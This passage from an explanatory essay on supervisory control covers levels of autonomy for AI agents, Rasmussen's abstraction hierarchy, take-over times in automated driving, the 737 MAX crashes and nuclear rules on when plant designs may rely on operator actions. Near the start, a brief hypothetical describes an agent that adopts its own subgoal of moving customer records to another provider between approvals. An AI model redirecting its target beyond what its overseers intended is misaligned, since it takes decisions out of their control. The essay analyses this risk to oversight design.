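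Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can ask before every step, and a simple one can run unattended on a simple task. They suggest that an independent body test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. An agent given a new tool would need its certificate renewed.

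Their proposed test doesn't quite fit this idea, because it measures how much help the agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it succeeds it is rated level 5. If it fails, the testers repeat the tasks with more and more help until it succeeds. An agent that could do everything alone, but whose developers built it to consult the user, would be rated level 5, although by Feng and colleagues' own definition it belongs at level 3.

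Other schemes build on the same two scales. The TrustX framework adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own five levels for AI in programming and maps them onto Sheridan and Verplank's ten.

### Speed and goals

A system can meet or fail the four conditions for supervisory control at almost any level, because the conditions depend on how fast each party acts and who may change the target. The scales give the order of events but not their durations. Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 to 7 distinguish a person who responds before the action from one who is told afterwards, but the 30-day notice and the 60-second notice are both at level 6.

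The same gap exists for AI agents. Two agents at Feng and colleagues' level 4 might each ask for approval once an hour, while one takes a step every ten minutes and the other every ten seconds. The first agent's approver must keep track of six steps between requests, and the second's must keep track of 360. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so a level-4 agent may have no human approver, and both sides may work in seconds.

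The older scales take the goal as given, so they can't grade a machine that changes it. In Sheridan and Verplank's table, only the person can ask for options, and Johnson and colleagues infer from this that the person always starts the activity. In Endsley and Kaber's scale, "generating" means finding ways to reach goals that the system already has.

Feng and colleagues come closer, because their levels determine who can redirect the agent, though not how far the agent may redirect itself. Suppose a company asks two agents to reduce its computing bill and requires approval for any payment. One agent may only switch off idle servers from a list. The other may look for savings of its own, and adopts the subgoal of moving customer records to a cheaper provider, which involves no payment. Both are at level 4, but only the second can change its own target between approvals.

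## Which level of purpose does the human keep?

If a company asks an agent to cut its computing bill and the agent moves its customer records to another provider, the company has kept one goal for itself and left the goals below it to the agent. Describing which goals each side holds requires a scale for goals. By the early 1980s, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, of Risø National Laboratory, had developed one called the abstraction hierarchy, partly from records of computer technicians and plant operators talking through their work.

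### Five levels, from purpose to pipework

The hierarchy describes the same system in five ways. The table uses the example of cooling a pressurised-water reactor, a common type of nuclear power station, in the hours after a shutdown. The chain reaction has stopped by then, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat.

| Level | What it describes | Reactor cooling after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
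| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Keep the fuel intact, so that radioactive material stays inside it |
| Abstract function | Flows and balances of energy, mass and information | Remove heat as fast as the fuel produces it |
| Generalised function | Standard functions, whatever the equipment | Circulate coolant, transfer heat, supply water |
| Physical function | What particular components do | A pump raises the pressure, a valve opens, a motor draws current |
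| Physical form | Location, size, shape and material of the parts | A pump in the basement, a pipe 15 cm wide, a worn seal |

Suppose the reactor produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. Two hours after shutdown the fuel still gives off about 1% of that, 30 megawatts. The plant can remove this heat through its steam generators, heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. At atmospheric pressure each kilogram that boils away removes about 2.26 megajoules, so the plant needs roughly 13 kilograms of water a second. The 30 megawatts belong to the abstract function, and supplying the water is a generalised function. An electric pump, a steam-driven pump or a fire engine could deliver the water, and these options differ only at the two lowest levels.

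Each level provides the reason for the one below it and the means for the one above. The pump runs to supply water, and the plant supplies water to remove heat. Sheridan and Hennessy apply this to control decisions, which take their reasons from the level above and their resources from the level below. A function can use several pumps, and each pump may also serve other functions. In many reactors, the pumps that top up the coolant on an ordinary day also inject water in an emergency.

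Moving up a level adds information as well as removing detail. Nobody could find the figure of 13 kilograms a second by examining a pump, because it follows from what the plant has to achieve. For the same reason, a fault exists only in relation to a purpose. A stopped pump is a fault only if the plant needs its water. But to explain why the pump stopped, someone has to look at a lower level, where they might find a seized bearing. In Rasmussen's terms, reasons for proper function run from the top down and causes of malfunction from the bottom up.

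An operator in trouble has difficulty choosing which level to look at, as Rasmussen and Lind (1982) point out in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*. To make up for a loss of water, he needs only the level of flows, because if too little is arriving he can start another pump. To repair the first pump, he needs the physical form. The right level therefore depends on his goal, but his goal depends on what is wrong, and he doesn't know that until he has looked. Rasmussen and Lind call this a circular relation.

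Morten Lind developed the abstract function into a modelling method. His report *Multilevel Flow Modelling of Process Plant for Diagnosis and Control* describes a pressurised-water reactor as a network of mass and energy flows. He later criticised the hierarchy in *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain*, arguing that its levels and the relations between them were too vaguely defined, and objecting to fixing the number of levels. An automatic valve controller, for example, could belong to more than one level. Rasmussen's figure lists control loops under generalised function and flows of information under abstract function, and the controller is also a physical object. The number of levels matters less for the question of who sets the goals. Sheridan and Hennessy use three, which they call purpose, function and equipment.

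### What automation took first

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen also divided human behaviour into three kinds:

- **Skill-based** behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle.
- **Rule-based** behaviour starts when a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule to it, such as a recipe or an operating procedure.
- **Knowledge-based** behaviour is for situations that no rule fits. The person has to state the goal, think of possible plans and work out from an understanding of the system what each would do.

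Reading one flow meter can require all three. An operator holding a flow at its set point just keeps the needle in place. If the meter shows a flow although the valve is closed, he follows a rule and recalibrates the meter. If it still shows a flow after that, he has no more rules to follow and has to think about what could be happening in the pipes, such as a leak.

Automation took over these kinds of work from the bottom up. Control loops came first and held readings steady, and automated rules followed. In a nuclear plant, automatic systems insert the control rods and start the emergency cooling when conditions become extreme, and the operators deal with what follows. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report, found the same pattern in air defence. The machine does most of the skill-based tasks and some of the rule-based ones, and people keep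 the knowledge-based work. The report treated knowledge-based work as human almost by definition and quoted a 1997 judgement that automated planning and decision-making remained rare. That judgement is out of date now that AI agents draw up their own plans.

Their other warning has held up better. A designer who automates every task a machine can do leaves people with whatever remains. If the remaining tasks don't fit together, operators can't form the mental model of the process that they need for knowledge-based work. Automating the lower kinds of work can therefore make people worse at the one kind they were supposed to keep, in addition to the skill they lose through disuse.

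The three kinds of behaviour describe a person and the five levels of the hierarchy describe a plant, so the kinds don't correspond to the levels. A pilot may pick an alternative airport by following a rule, while a mechanic has to reason hard about a single bolt.

### Levels of purpose are not levels of time

In the control hierarchies that Albus designed for vehicles, each higher level plans further ahead. The abstraction hierarchy puts purposes at the top and equipment at the bottom, but in a reactor the purposes can change faster than the state of the equipment. Anybody in the control room can question in a second whether the plant should be running. In an emergency shutdown, the control rods drop into the core in about two seconds, and the plant's main task changes from producing electricity to getting rid of heat. Cooling the plant from 290 °C to 90 °C then takes more than three and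 a half hours, because US operators typically have to stay below about 55 °C an hour to protect the thick steel of the reactor vessel.

Supervisory control depends on the difference in speed between human and machine. Its second condition is that only the slow layer changes the target, and even a high-level purpose can change quickly. A machine that revised the plant's purposes every few seconds would violate this condition, just as one that kept moving a set point would.

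The psychologist Erik Hollnagel made speed part of the model. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, 2003) treats the driver and the car as one system with four control loops that run at the same time.

| Loop | What it does | Typical duration | Automation in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Chooses the destination and the criteria for the drive | Minutes, mostly before the journey | Low |
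| Monitoring | Follows the car's condition and position, traffic and hazards | Ten minutes to the whole journey | Low |
| Regulating | Sets speed and position relative to other traffic | One second to one minute | Medium |
| Tracking | Holds speed, distance and lane | Under one second | High |

Targeting is the top level and happens rarely, but it takes less time than monitoring. Higher and lower loops affect each other. A driver who has to arrive earlier may overtake more riskily, and a safety system that suddenly intervenes in tracking can disrupt the regulating loop and even monitoring.

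Hollnagel and colleagues complain that models such as Rasmussen's place control on one level at a time, whereas a driver can hold the lane, overtake and keep an eye on the fuel at once. This is a little unfair to Rasmussen, whose 1983 diagram includes a note that the levels interact and aren't alternatives. But he gave no durations for the levels, and without them nobody can check whether one loop has settled before another acts.

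### Who sets the subgoals?

The experts at the National Research Council's 1983 workshop concluded that supervisory control systems "can never be completely closed", because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. The machine could close any number of control loops, but the supervisor had to be able to choose their targets.

The claim that people set the subgoals was wrong as a prediction about what machines can do, since AI agents now choose subgoals all the time. It makes more sense as a requirement that a person be *able* to set them, which doesn't prevent the machine from setting them too. Operators never set all the subgoals themselves. Rasmussen and Lind divide control decisions among the designer, the operator and the computer. The designer of an emergency cooling system, for example, decides at what pressure its pumps will start years in advance, with plenty of time to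 think. When a machine chooses subgoals during operation and nobody uses the power to change them, the human in practice keeps only the top level of purpose.

There is a good case that the human needs to keep only the top level of purpose. Many physical arrangements can serve the same purpose, so a supervisor who wants the fuel to stay cool has no reason to prefer one pump to another. People can also attend to only a few things at once, and someone who follows every valve may neglect the fuel. The workshop's comparison with an office supports this view, since a manager who had to approve every step would have little need for staff.

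Rasmussen adds that people already deal with each other in this way. At work, we predict what colleagues will do from their intentions and from common sense about human abilities, not from their physiology. He expected people to deal with complex technical systems increasingly in the same way. A passenger in a driverless taxi does so today by giving an address and leaving the three lower loops to the car.

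In the reactor, this works as long as the purpose is clear and the instruments are right. Suppose a machine has to supply 13 kilograms of water a second and the electric pump fails. The machine starts the steam-driven pump. The supervisor sees that the water leaving the core is no hotter than before and doesn't need to know which pump is running.

Now suppose 200 tonnes of fresh water are left in the tank, enough for a little over four hours. Seawater from beside the plant would cool the fuel just as well, but the salt could ruin the steam generators, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to replace. The plant should wait if more fresh water will arrive in three hours, but will have to use seawater if it will take six. A supervisor who told the machine only to keep the fuel cool has left this choice to the machine, probably without realising there was one.

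The supervisor could have settled this case by adding to the stated purpose that the machine should spare the steam generators where possible. But somebody has to think of each such case beforehand, and Sheridan and Hennessy doubted that anybody could write down the full list. They remark that a system usually has as many measures of success as there are people involved, and that these can be expressed only in vague terms. People often discover what they want when they see what they would have to give up for it, and that shows up at the lower levels. According to Rasmussen, engineers designing plants likewise go back and forth between purpose and physical form instead of deriving the form from the purpose in one pass.

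A supervisor at the top also has to know whether the machine is achieving the purpose, and he can only find out from instruments that belong to lower levels. The best-known example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open on top of the pressuriser, a tank whose water level normally indicates how much water is in the system. The open valve let cooling water escape from the reactor but made the level in the tank rise. The operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

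One operator, Frederick, told Congress that he had interpreted the gauge through the emergency procedures, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. He said that hardly any of the instruments directly measured what was happening in the system. His colleague Faust said they were still trying to find the right procedure, and that it had not been written. In Rasmussen's terms, they kept looking for a rule in a situation that called for knowledge-based reasoning.

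The accident is weaker evidence against keeping only the top level than it first appears. The operators had access to readings from the whole plant, and the emergency pumps had started automatically. If nobody had touched the pumps, the core would probably have survived. Access to the lower levels helps only a supervisor who can interpret the readings, which in this case meant knowing that a leak at the top of the tank can push the water level up. But a supervisor who saw only "water level: high" could not have discovered that the summary was wrong.

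Sheridan and Hennessy refer to British Steel's experience with systems in which the computer ran the process and people only supplied data or acted when told to. Operators in that position can have great difficulty judging whether the process is meeting its goals, noticing that the automatic system is failing, and taking over from it.

*Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) applied Hollnagel's four loops, now called the Extended Control Model, to 22 airline crews in flight simulators. Ten of the crews took off from Amsterdam in a simulated Airbus A330. The oil in one engine overheated, and then a lightning strike damaged the thrust controls and made the automatic throttle unreliable in a way that no manual described. Amsterdam was the more convenient airport to return to, but a storm was approaching it. To choose a destination,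 the top-level decision, the crews had to weigh the weather against what the aircraft could still do.

The other twelve crews flew a Boeing 747 through a failed approach, an autopilot fault and a bird strike that damaged three of the four engines. Across both experiments, good performance was associated with frequent and regular interaction between the loops. That doesn't prove that the interaction improved performance, since better crews may have had more attention to spare. The pilots were also flying the aircraft, so they had far more contact with the lower loops than someone who supervises an AI agent.

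So the top level alone is enough only if the purpose is complete and the supervisor can check it without relying on the machine's summary. The seawater case fails the first requirement and Three Mile Island fails the second. The supervisor still doesn't have to watch every level all the time. Sheridan and Hennessy suggested displays with some modes that give direct access to the details and others that give a summary from the computer. They also wanted supervisors to be able to get information and exercise control at any level, because designers can't know in advance which level an emergency will involve.

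Operators may also need more information from the levels above them. Sheridan and Hennessy report a proposal that designers should tell operators why they built equipment and procedures as they did. An operator who knows why a safety interlock exists, and not only how it works, can judge without calling the designer whether it is acceptable to bypass it in an emergency.

For the reactor, a useful display would show, beside the core temperature, how much fresh water is left and when the next delivery is expected. These two water figures are not purposes, but the supervisor could use them to see when keeping the fuel cool will start to conflict with saving the steam generators, and how many hours remain to decide between them.

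## How quickly can a supervisor step in?

The reactor's supervisor has hours to choose between fresh water and seawater, while a driver whose car hands back control has seconds. Both need time to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act.

Suppose a driver is reading while his car steers itself along a motorway. The car detects a crashed vehicle in the lane and sounds a warning. He looks up (noticing), sees the wreck and a lorry in the next lane (understanding), chooses to brake instead of swerving (deciding), and moves his foot to the pedal and presses it (acting). These four parts overlap, because his hands may be back on the wheel before he knows why. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, note that the time drivers need to get into position hardly changes from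 one situation to another, but the time until they consciously steer or brake does.

### Taking back the wheel

Most of the measurements come from cars. The standards body SAE International grades driving automation in levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver may do something else until the car issues a take-over request.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They measured the time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres. The shortest mean was 0.69 seconds. The longest was 19.79 seconds, in an experiment that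 gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to separate the causes. Their baseline is a Level 3 driver with free hands who is doing a visual task, such as reading, when a sound warns of an imminent collision, and other traffic is not a factor. Each row of the table differs from this baseline in one feature.

| Situation | Estimated mean take-over time |
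|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No warning sound | 2.66 s |
| Device held in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The effects multiply in this model. A Level 3 driver who is holding a phone in traffic would need about 5.2 seconds to take over when the situation isn't urgent.

Urgency makes the largest difference, which Zhang and colleagues explain by separating the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with a minute to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking over, so the 19.79 seconds don't show that people need 20 seconds. A fast response isn't necessarily safe, because some drivers under time pressure brake or steer dangerously hard.

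Level 3 drivers took about a third longer to take over than Level 2 drivers, in a model that adjusted for urgency, warnings and what the driver was doing. Level 2 drivers must pay attention all the time and Level 3 drivers only occasionally, so the difference suggests that people respond more slowly when they have to pay attention less often. But only 62 of the 520 mean times came from Level 2, and the comparison is mostly between different studies.

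Drivers also took over about a second faster the second time than the first. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so the average of 2.72 seconds is probably too short for a driver who hasn't had to take over for months. The effect of an alert is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that a take-over request saved about 0.58 seconds, roughly a fifth of the average time, while *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a reduction of about 65%.

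Average response times are a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has the long slow tail usually seen in such data, about one driver in 60 would have needed more than the seven seconds the experiment allowed. Zhang and colleagues add that the published means exclude drivers who never react.

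Take-over experiments commonly use a "time budget" of seven seconds, meaning the time between the request and the point where the car can no longer cope. The experiments that Liang and colleagues compare recommend budgets between 5 and 15 seconds. The take-over time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget exceeded it by six seconds on average. The extra time matters because researchers usually measure take-over time only until the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10%, when the car is still heading for the obstacle. Schwarz cites data suggesting that, after highly automated driving, a driver may need about 15 seconds to take back control and as many as 40 before the car is fully steady. However, drivers may mistake very early requests for false alarms.

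On real roads, many drivers take over without waiting for a request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 take-overs by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, and examines 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged. Many of these drivers were evidently watching the road, as Level 2 systems require.

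The drivers' first action often didn't end the danger. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Among the cases with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou's figures cover only take-overs, so they leave out any driver who should have stepped in and didn't.

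Manufacturers' test drivers were faster still. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 take-overs by these drivers. But being ready to take over is a test driver's job, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter reading the news would respond.

### Out of the loop

Researchers call a supervisor "out of the loop" when he no longer follows the process well enough to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem, and then made the program fail. People with low "situation awareness", a poor grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness mainly because they had switched from solving the problem to watching the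 program solve it. Those who had more control over the task lost less awareness.

Kaber and Endsley tested recovery from automation failures with a game in which thirty students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before they reached the centre. The computer helped at one of the ten levels on Endsley and Kaber's scale. In two ten-minute runs, the automation failed three times at random moments and the student worked by hand for a minute. Students recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been working at levels where boxes were queued in advance for the computer. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the students thinking about the boxes to come and ignoring what was happening on the screen.

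One of the two levels with slow recovery, "automated decision making", was also among the levels at which students best understood the state of the task when the experimenters froze the screen and questioned them. Good awareness during normal running therefore didn't guarantee a quick recovery. The other level, "batch processing", is only third out of ten, so recovery doesn't simply get slower with each step up the scale.

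In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues looked for an overall pattern across 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the computer did more at one stage of the work or took on later stages. Few experiments reported effect sizes in a comparable form, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

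| What they compared with the degree of automation | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help in normal running and hurt after a failure. Onnasch and her colleagues compared this with felling trees, since a taller tree has further to fall. The pattern was much stronger in six experiments where the computer went from analysing the situation to choosing the action, with correlations of +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 after a failure. They concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

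The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, and both came from the team's own group. Still, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a result in the same direction from a simulated weapon system. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they decided whether to fire than when the system was fully automated.

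A designer also can't use rankings to work out how many seconds a more automated system will add to an operator's recovery time. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex plant, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable. This is a good reason not to apply the numbers to a control room, but it gives no reason to expect that experienced operators would recover faster if they were less involved.

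### The operator who gets only the hard cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why automation can make the person supervising it worse at the job. She argued that designers regard people as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. This leaves the operator with the hard tasks that remain, as the US Army report on air defence also warned, along with watching the system and taking over when it fails.

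Even motivated people can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so they need an alarm to alert them to problems. When the alarm sounds, the operator needs time to understand the state of the plant. Bainbridge pointed out that operators in manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a computer in an emergency doesn't get that preparation.

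The operator then has to act by hand. Manual skill declines without use, and people recall knowledge more slowly if they seldom need it, so an experienced operator may become inexperienced after years of monitoring. Yet automation usually fails in abnormal situations, which need more skill than usual. The first generation of supervisors may still manage because they learned the work by hand, but their successors won't have that experience.

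Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Simulators can provide some of the missing practice, and airlines train pilots with them, but instructors can only simulate failures that somebody has thought of.

### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX. It tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could tilt the tail by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A pilot could counter this with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them.

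Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the fault, counter it straight away and, if it continued, cut power to the motor that moves the tail. An internal document from June 2018, later published by a US House committee, gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and noted that a reaction slower than ten seconds had proved catastrophic. The time to harm was therefore around ten seconds and the margin about six.

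The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption after two crashes. It reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. During the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off other warnings. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but no warning mentioned MCAS.

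On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the captain countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and 189 people died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and took more than three minutes to cut power to the motor that moves the tail. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, who had a bulletin that Boeing issued after the first crash, cut the power about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They later restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

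The four-second assumption was a plausible estimate of how soon a pilot notices the nose dropping and pulls back. The Lion Air captain did that again and again. But understanding why the nose kept dropping took far longer, and only that would have led him to the right switches. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the US and nine other aviation authorities, also criticised the assumptions about pilots' responses and called for a review of them.

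The crashes are better evidence for Bainbridge's point about rare cases than for the usual out-of-the-loop problem, since the crews were flying by hand and fully alert. The pilots faced a failure they had never practised, and the first crew had never been told it was possible.

### Fewer faults, slower responses

Condition 4 for supervisory control requires that the time to harm exceed the response time. This is hard to check, since response time varies with the machine's reliability. A designer who measures how quickly operators respond to today's machine can't assume the same figure for a more reliable one, because they will have less practice stepping in and less reason to watch it.

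In a made-up example, a machine has ten faults a year, and each causes an accident unless the operator responds within ten seconds. Half the responses take less than four seconds, and about two-thirds are within a factor of 1.5 of four seconds. If response times again follow a log-normal curve, about 1.2% take longer than ten seconds, so there is an accident every eight years or a little more, on average.

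Engineers then improve the machine until it has one fault a year. The operator now deals with a tenth as many faults, and the typical response slows from four seconds to seven. About 19% of responses now come too late, so there is an accident roughly every five years. If the typical response had slowed only to six seconds, the accident rate would have been slightly lower than before the improvement.

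A more reliable machine is usually safer, as long as the remaining faults develop slowly or the operators keep practising. Asking people to step in more often keeps them in practice, but those who approve an AI agent's requests all day may stop reading them. Nuclear plant regulators have instead set how much time a design must allow before it may rely on an operator to act.

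## When do nuclear rules allow reliance on an operator?

Nuclear regulators assume that people respond slowly, so they want a power station to stay safe on its own for a while after something goes wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this time the grace period, during which a safety function such as cooling the fuel continues "with no necessity for action by personnel". Typical grace periods last from 20 minutes to 12 hours.

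A plant can get its grace period from automatic equipment, from passive systems that work by gravity or natural circulation, or from its materials, since a thick concrete building absorbs a lot of heat before it gets too hot. The reactor with 200 tonnes of fresh water in its tank has a grace period of a little over four hours if the pumps start by themselves. If an operator has to start the pumps, the steam generators get no water until he does, and in some designs they boil dry within minutes.

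### Why automatic systems act first

Operators are most likely to make mistakes in the first minutes of an accident, according to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. They are under stress and face many alarms before they know what has happened. The risk of error falls as they get more time to think.

In 1982, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered whether to require more automation. According to NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, they assumed rough failure rates of about one in 10,000 demands for automatic safety controls. For trained operators, the assumed rates were one in 100 in the stressful early phase and one in 1,000 later on.

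On these figures, people are a hundred times less reliable than the automatic controls when an accident begins. Yet the staff expected little benefit from further automation, because operators were responsible for only about 10% of the early actions. Automating half of those would have reduced the total risk by about 1%. Automating a fifth of the later actions as well would have reduced it by nearly 3%, and both changes together would have cost about $72 million. The staff warned that their ratio of benefit to cost could be ten to a hundred times too high or too low. In 2000 the NRC closed the question without a new requirement, because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the problem.

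### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

In the accident at Three Mile Island, the automatic systems acted faster than the people did. The approximate times below come from the preliminary chronology in *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), a bulletin that the NRC sent to power companies eight days after the accident.

| Time after the start | Automatic systems and the plant | Operators |
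|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pumps that feed the steam generators stop, and so does the turbine | |
| 3–6 s | A relief valve opens to lower the reactor's pressure | |
| 9–12 s | The control rods drop and stop the chain reaction | |
| 12–15 s | The relief valve should close but sticks open | |
| 30 s | Three backup feed pumps are running, but closed valves block their water | |
| 2 min | Emergency injection starts pumping water into the reactor | |
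| 4 min 30 s | | Stop one injection pump |
| 6 min | Water in the reactor system begins to boil | |
| 8 min | | Open the closed feed valves |
| 10 min 30 s | | Stop a second injection pump |
| 11–12 min | | Restart some injection |
| 1 h 15 min to 1 h 40 min | | Stop the main coolant pumps |
| 1 h 45 min to 2 h | The core begins to heat up | |
| 2 h 20 min | | Close a backup valve, which ends the leak |

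The automatic systems had done most of their work within two minutes. The core didn't begin to overheat until more than an hour and a half later, so the operators had plenty of time to find the open valve, but nobody closed it off for 2 hours and 20 minutes.

The control room gave the crew poor information. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operator Faust later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. A light showed that the power holding the relief valve open had gone off, and the crew took this to mean the valve had shut. The pipe downstream of the valve reached about 140 °C, above the 93 °C that one emergency procedure gave as the sign of an open valve. But the crew dismissed the reading because the pipe usually ran hot, as a valve had been leaking slightly for some time.

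A longer grace period would not have helped much, because the operators had misunderstood the accident from the start and kept finding reasons to believe their explanation. ONR warns its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on how operators perform and may not be the main one.

In its bulletin, the NRC told the owners of reactors from the same manufacturer to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. Once emergency injection had started, it had to continue until the plant met one of two conditions:

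- Both low-pressure pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons (about 3,800 litres) a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
- Injection had run for 20 minutes, and the coolant was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point.

At Three Mile Island, an operator stopped the first pump after it had run for only two and a half minutes. Waiting 20 minutes would not have been enough, because the coolant was still at its boiling point an hour into the accident. The second condition would have kept the pumps running, because it depends on the state of the reactor as well as on elapsed time.

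### Crediting an operator

Engineers "credit" an operator action when their safety analysis relies on someone to perform it. If a plant needs cooling water within 40 minutes of an accident, they can either credit an operator with starting the pump or install equipment that starts it automatically. The choice depends on how long the operator would take.

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) has published several editions of a standard on operator actions, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, let engineers decide early in a design whether an operator could start a safety system or whether automatic equipment had to. It set minimum times that included safety margins, and *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes these times as "simple timing requirements".

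ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) adds a fixed interval for diagnosis to an interval for the operator's actions, which grows with the number of manipulations. If the plant can't wait that long, the engineers have to automate the action. The society intended these intervals as minimum times that the plant's design had to provide, not as estimates of how fast a crew would actually work.

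The current edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), covers how to identify, calculate, validate and track the time limits for manual actions. One reason to measure a plant's own times is that the society validated the intervals in an earlier edition on analogue controls, and newer control rooms are digital. The NRC therefore warns in its *Standard Review Plan 18.0 Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a guide for staff who review applications, that those intervals may not be accurate, though it accepts the standard's way of breaking down a task.

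The NRC has no fixed number of minutes after which it stops checking an operator action. It compares two quantities instead:

- **Time available** comes from an analysis of how the plant responds to the accident. It ends when the action would come too late.
- **Time required** is how long the crew needs. Analysts list every step, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking a valve and starting a pump, and estimate a time for each.

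The time available has to exceed the time required by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both. One method the NRC accepts is to set the margin to the time needed to recover from the worst single mistake an operator could plausibly make. NRC staff look more closely at cases where the margin is small, for example less than 30 minutes.

The analysts may assume only the smallest crew that the plant's licence allows, and only the alarms, displays and equipment that would still work in the accident being analysed. If they need extra people, they have to include the time it takes to call them in. A separate group then checks the estimates, using at least two methods when the margin is short.

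Finally, the plant's crews perform the action in a full simulator in real time. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. An operating plant normally tests all its crews. If no manual strategy passes, the NRC expects the company to consider automation. Later changes to the equipment, procedures or training can slow the crews, so the company must also monitor whether they can still act in time.

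The procedure grew out of a problem with digital protection systems. Their separate channels may run the same software, so one error could disable them all, and an operator might be the remaining backup. In 2008, the NRC added a process for crediting operators in such cases to its *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms*. The Standard Review Plan now applies much the same process to manual actions in general.

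The 2008 guidance also limits computers that display emergency procedures. They may recommend a procedure, but the operator chooses and starts it. If the computer carries out steps automatically, the operator must be able to interrupt it, and it must pause wherever the crew has to make a decision.

With the method in Higgins, O'Hara and colleagues (2007), *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions*, NRC staff use estimates of risk to decide how thoroughly to review a change to an operator action. An action with a large effect on the chance of an accident gets a more detailed review than a minor one.

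### A worked example

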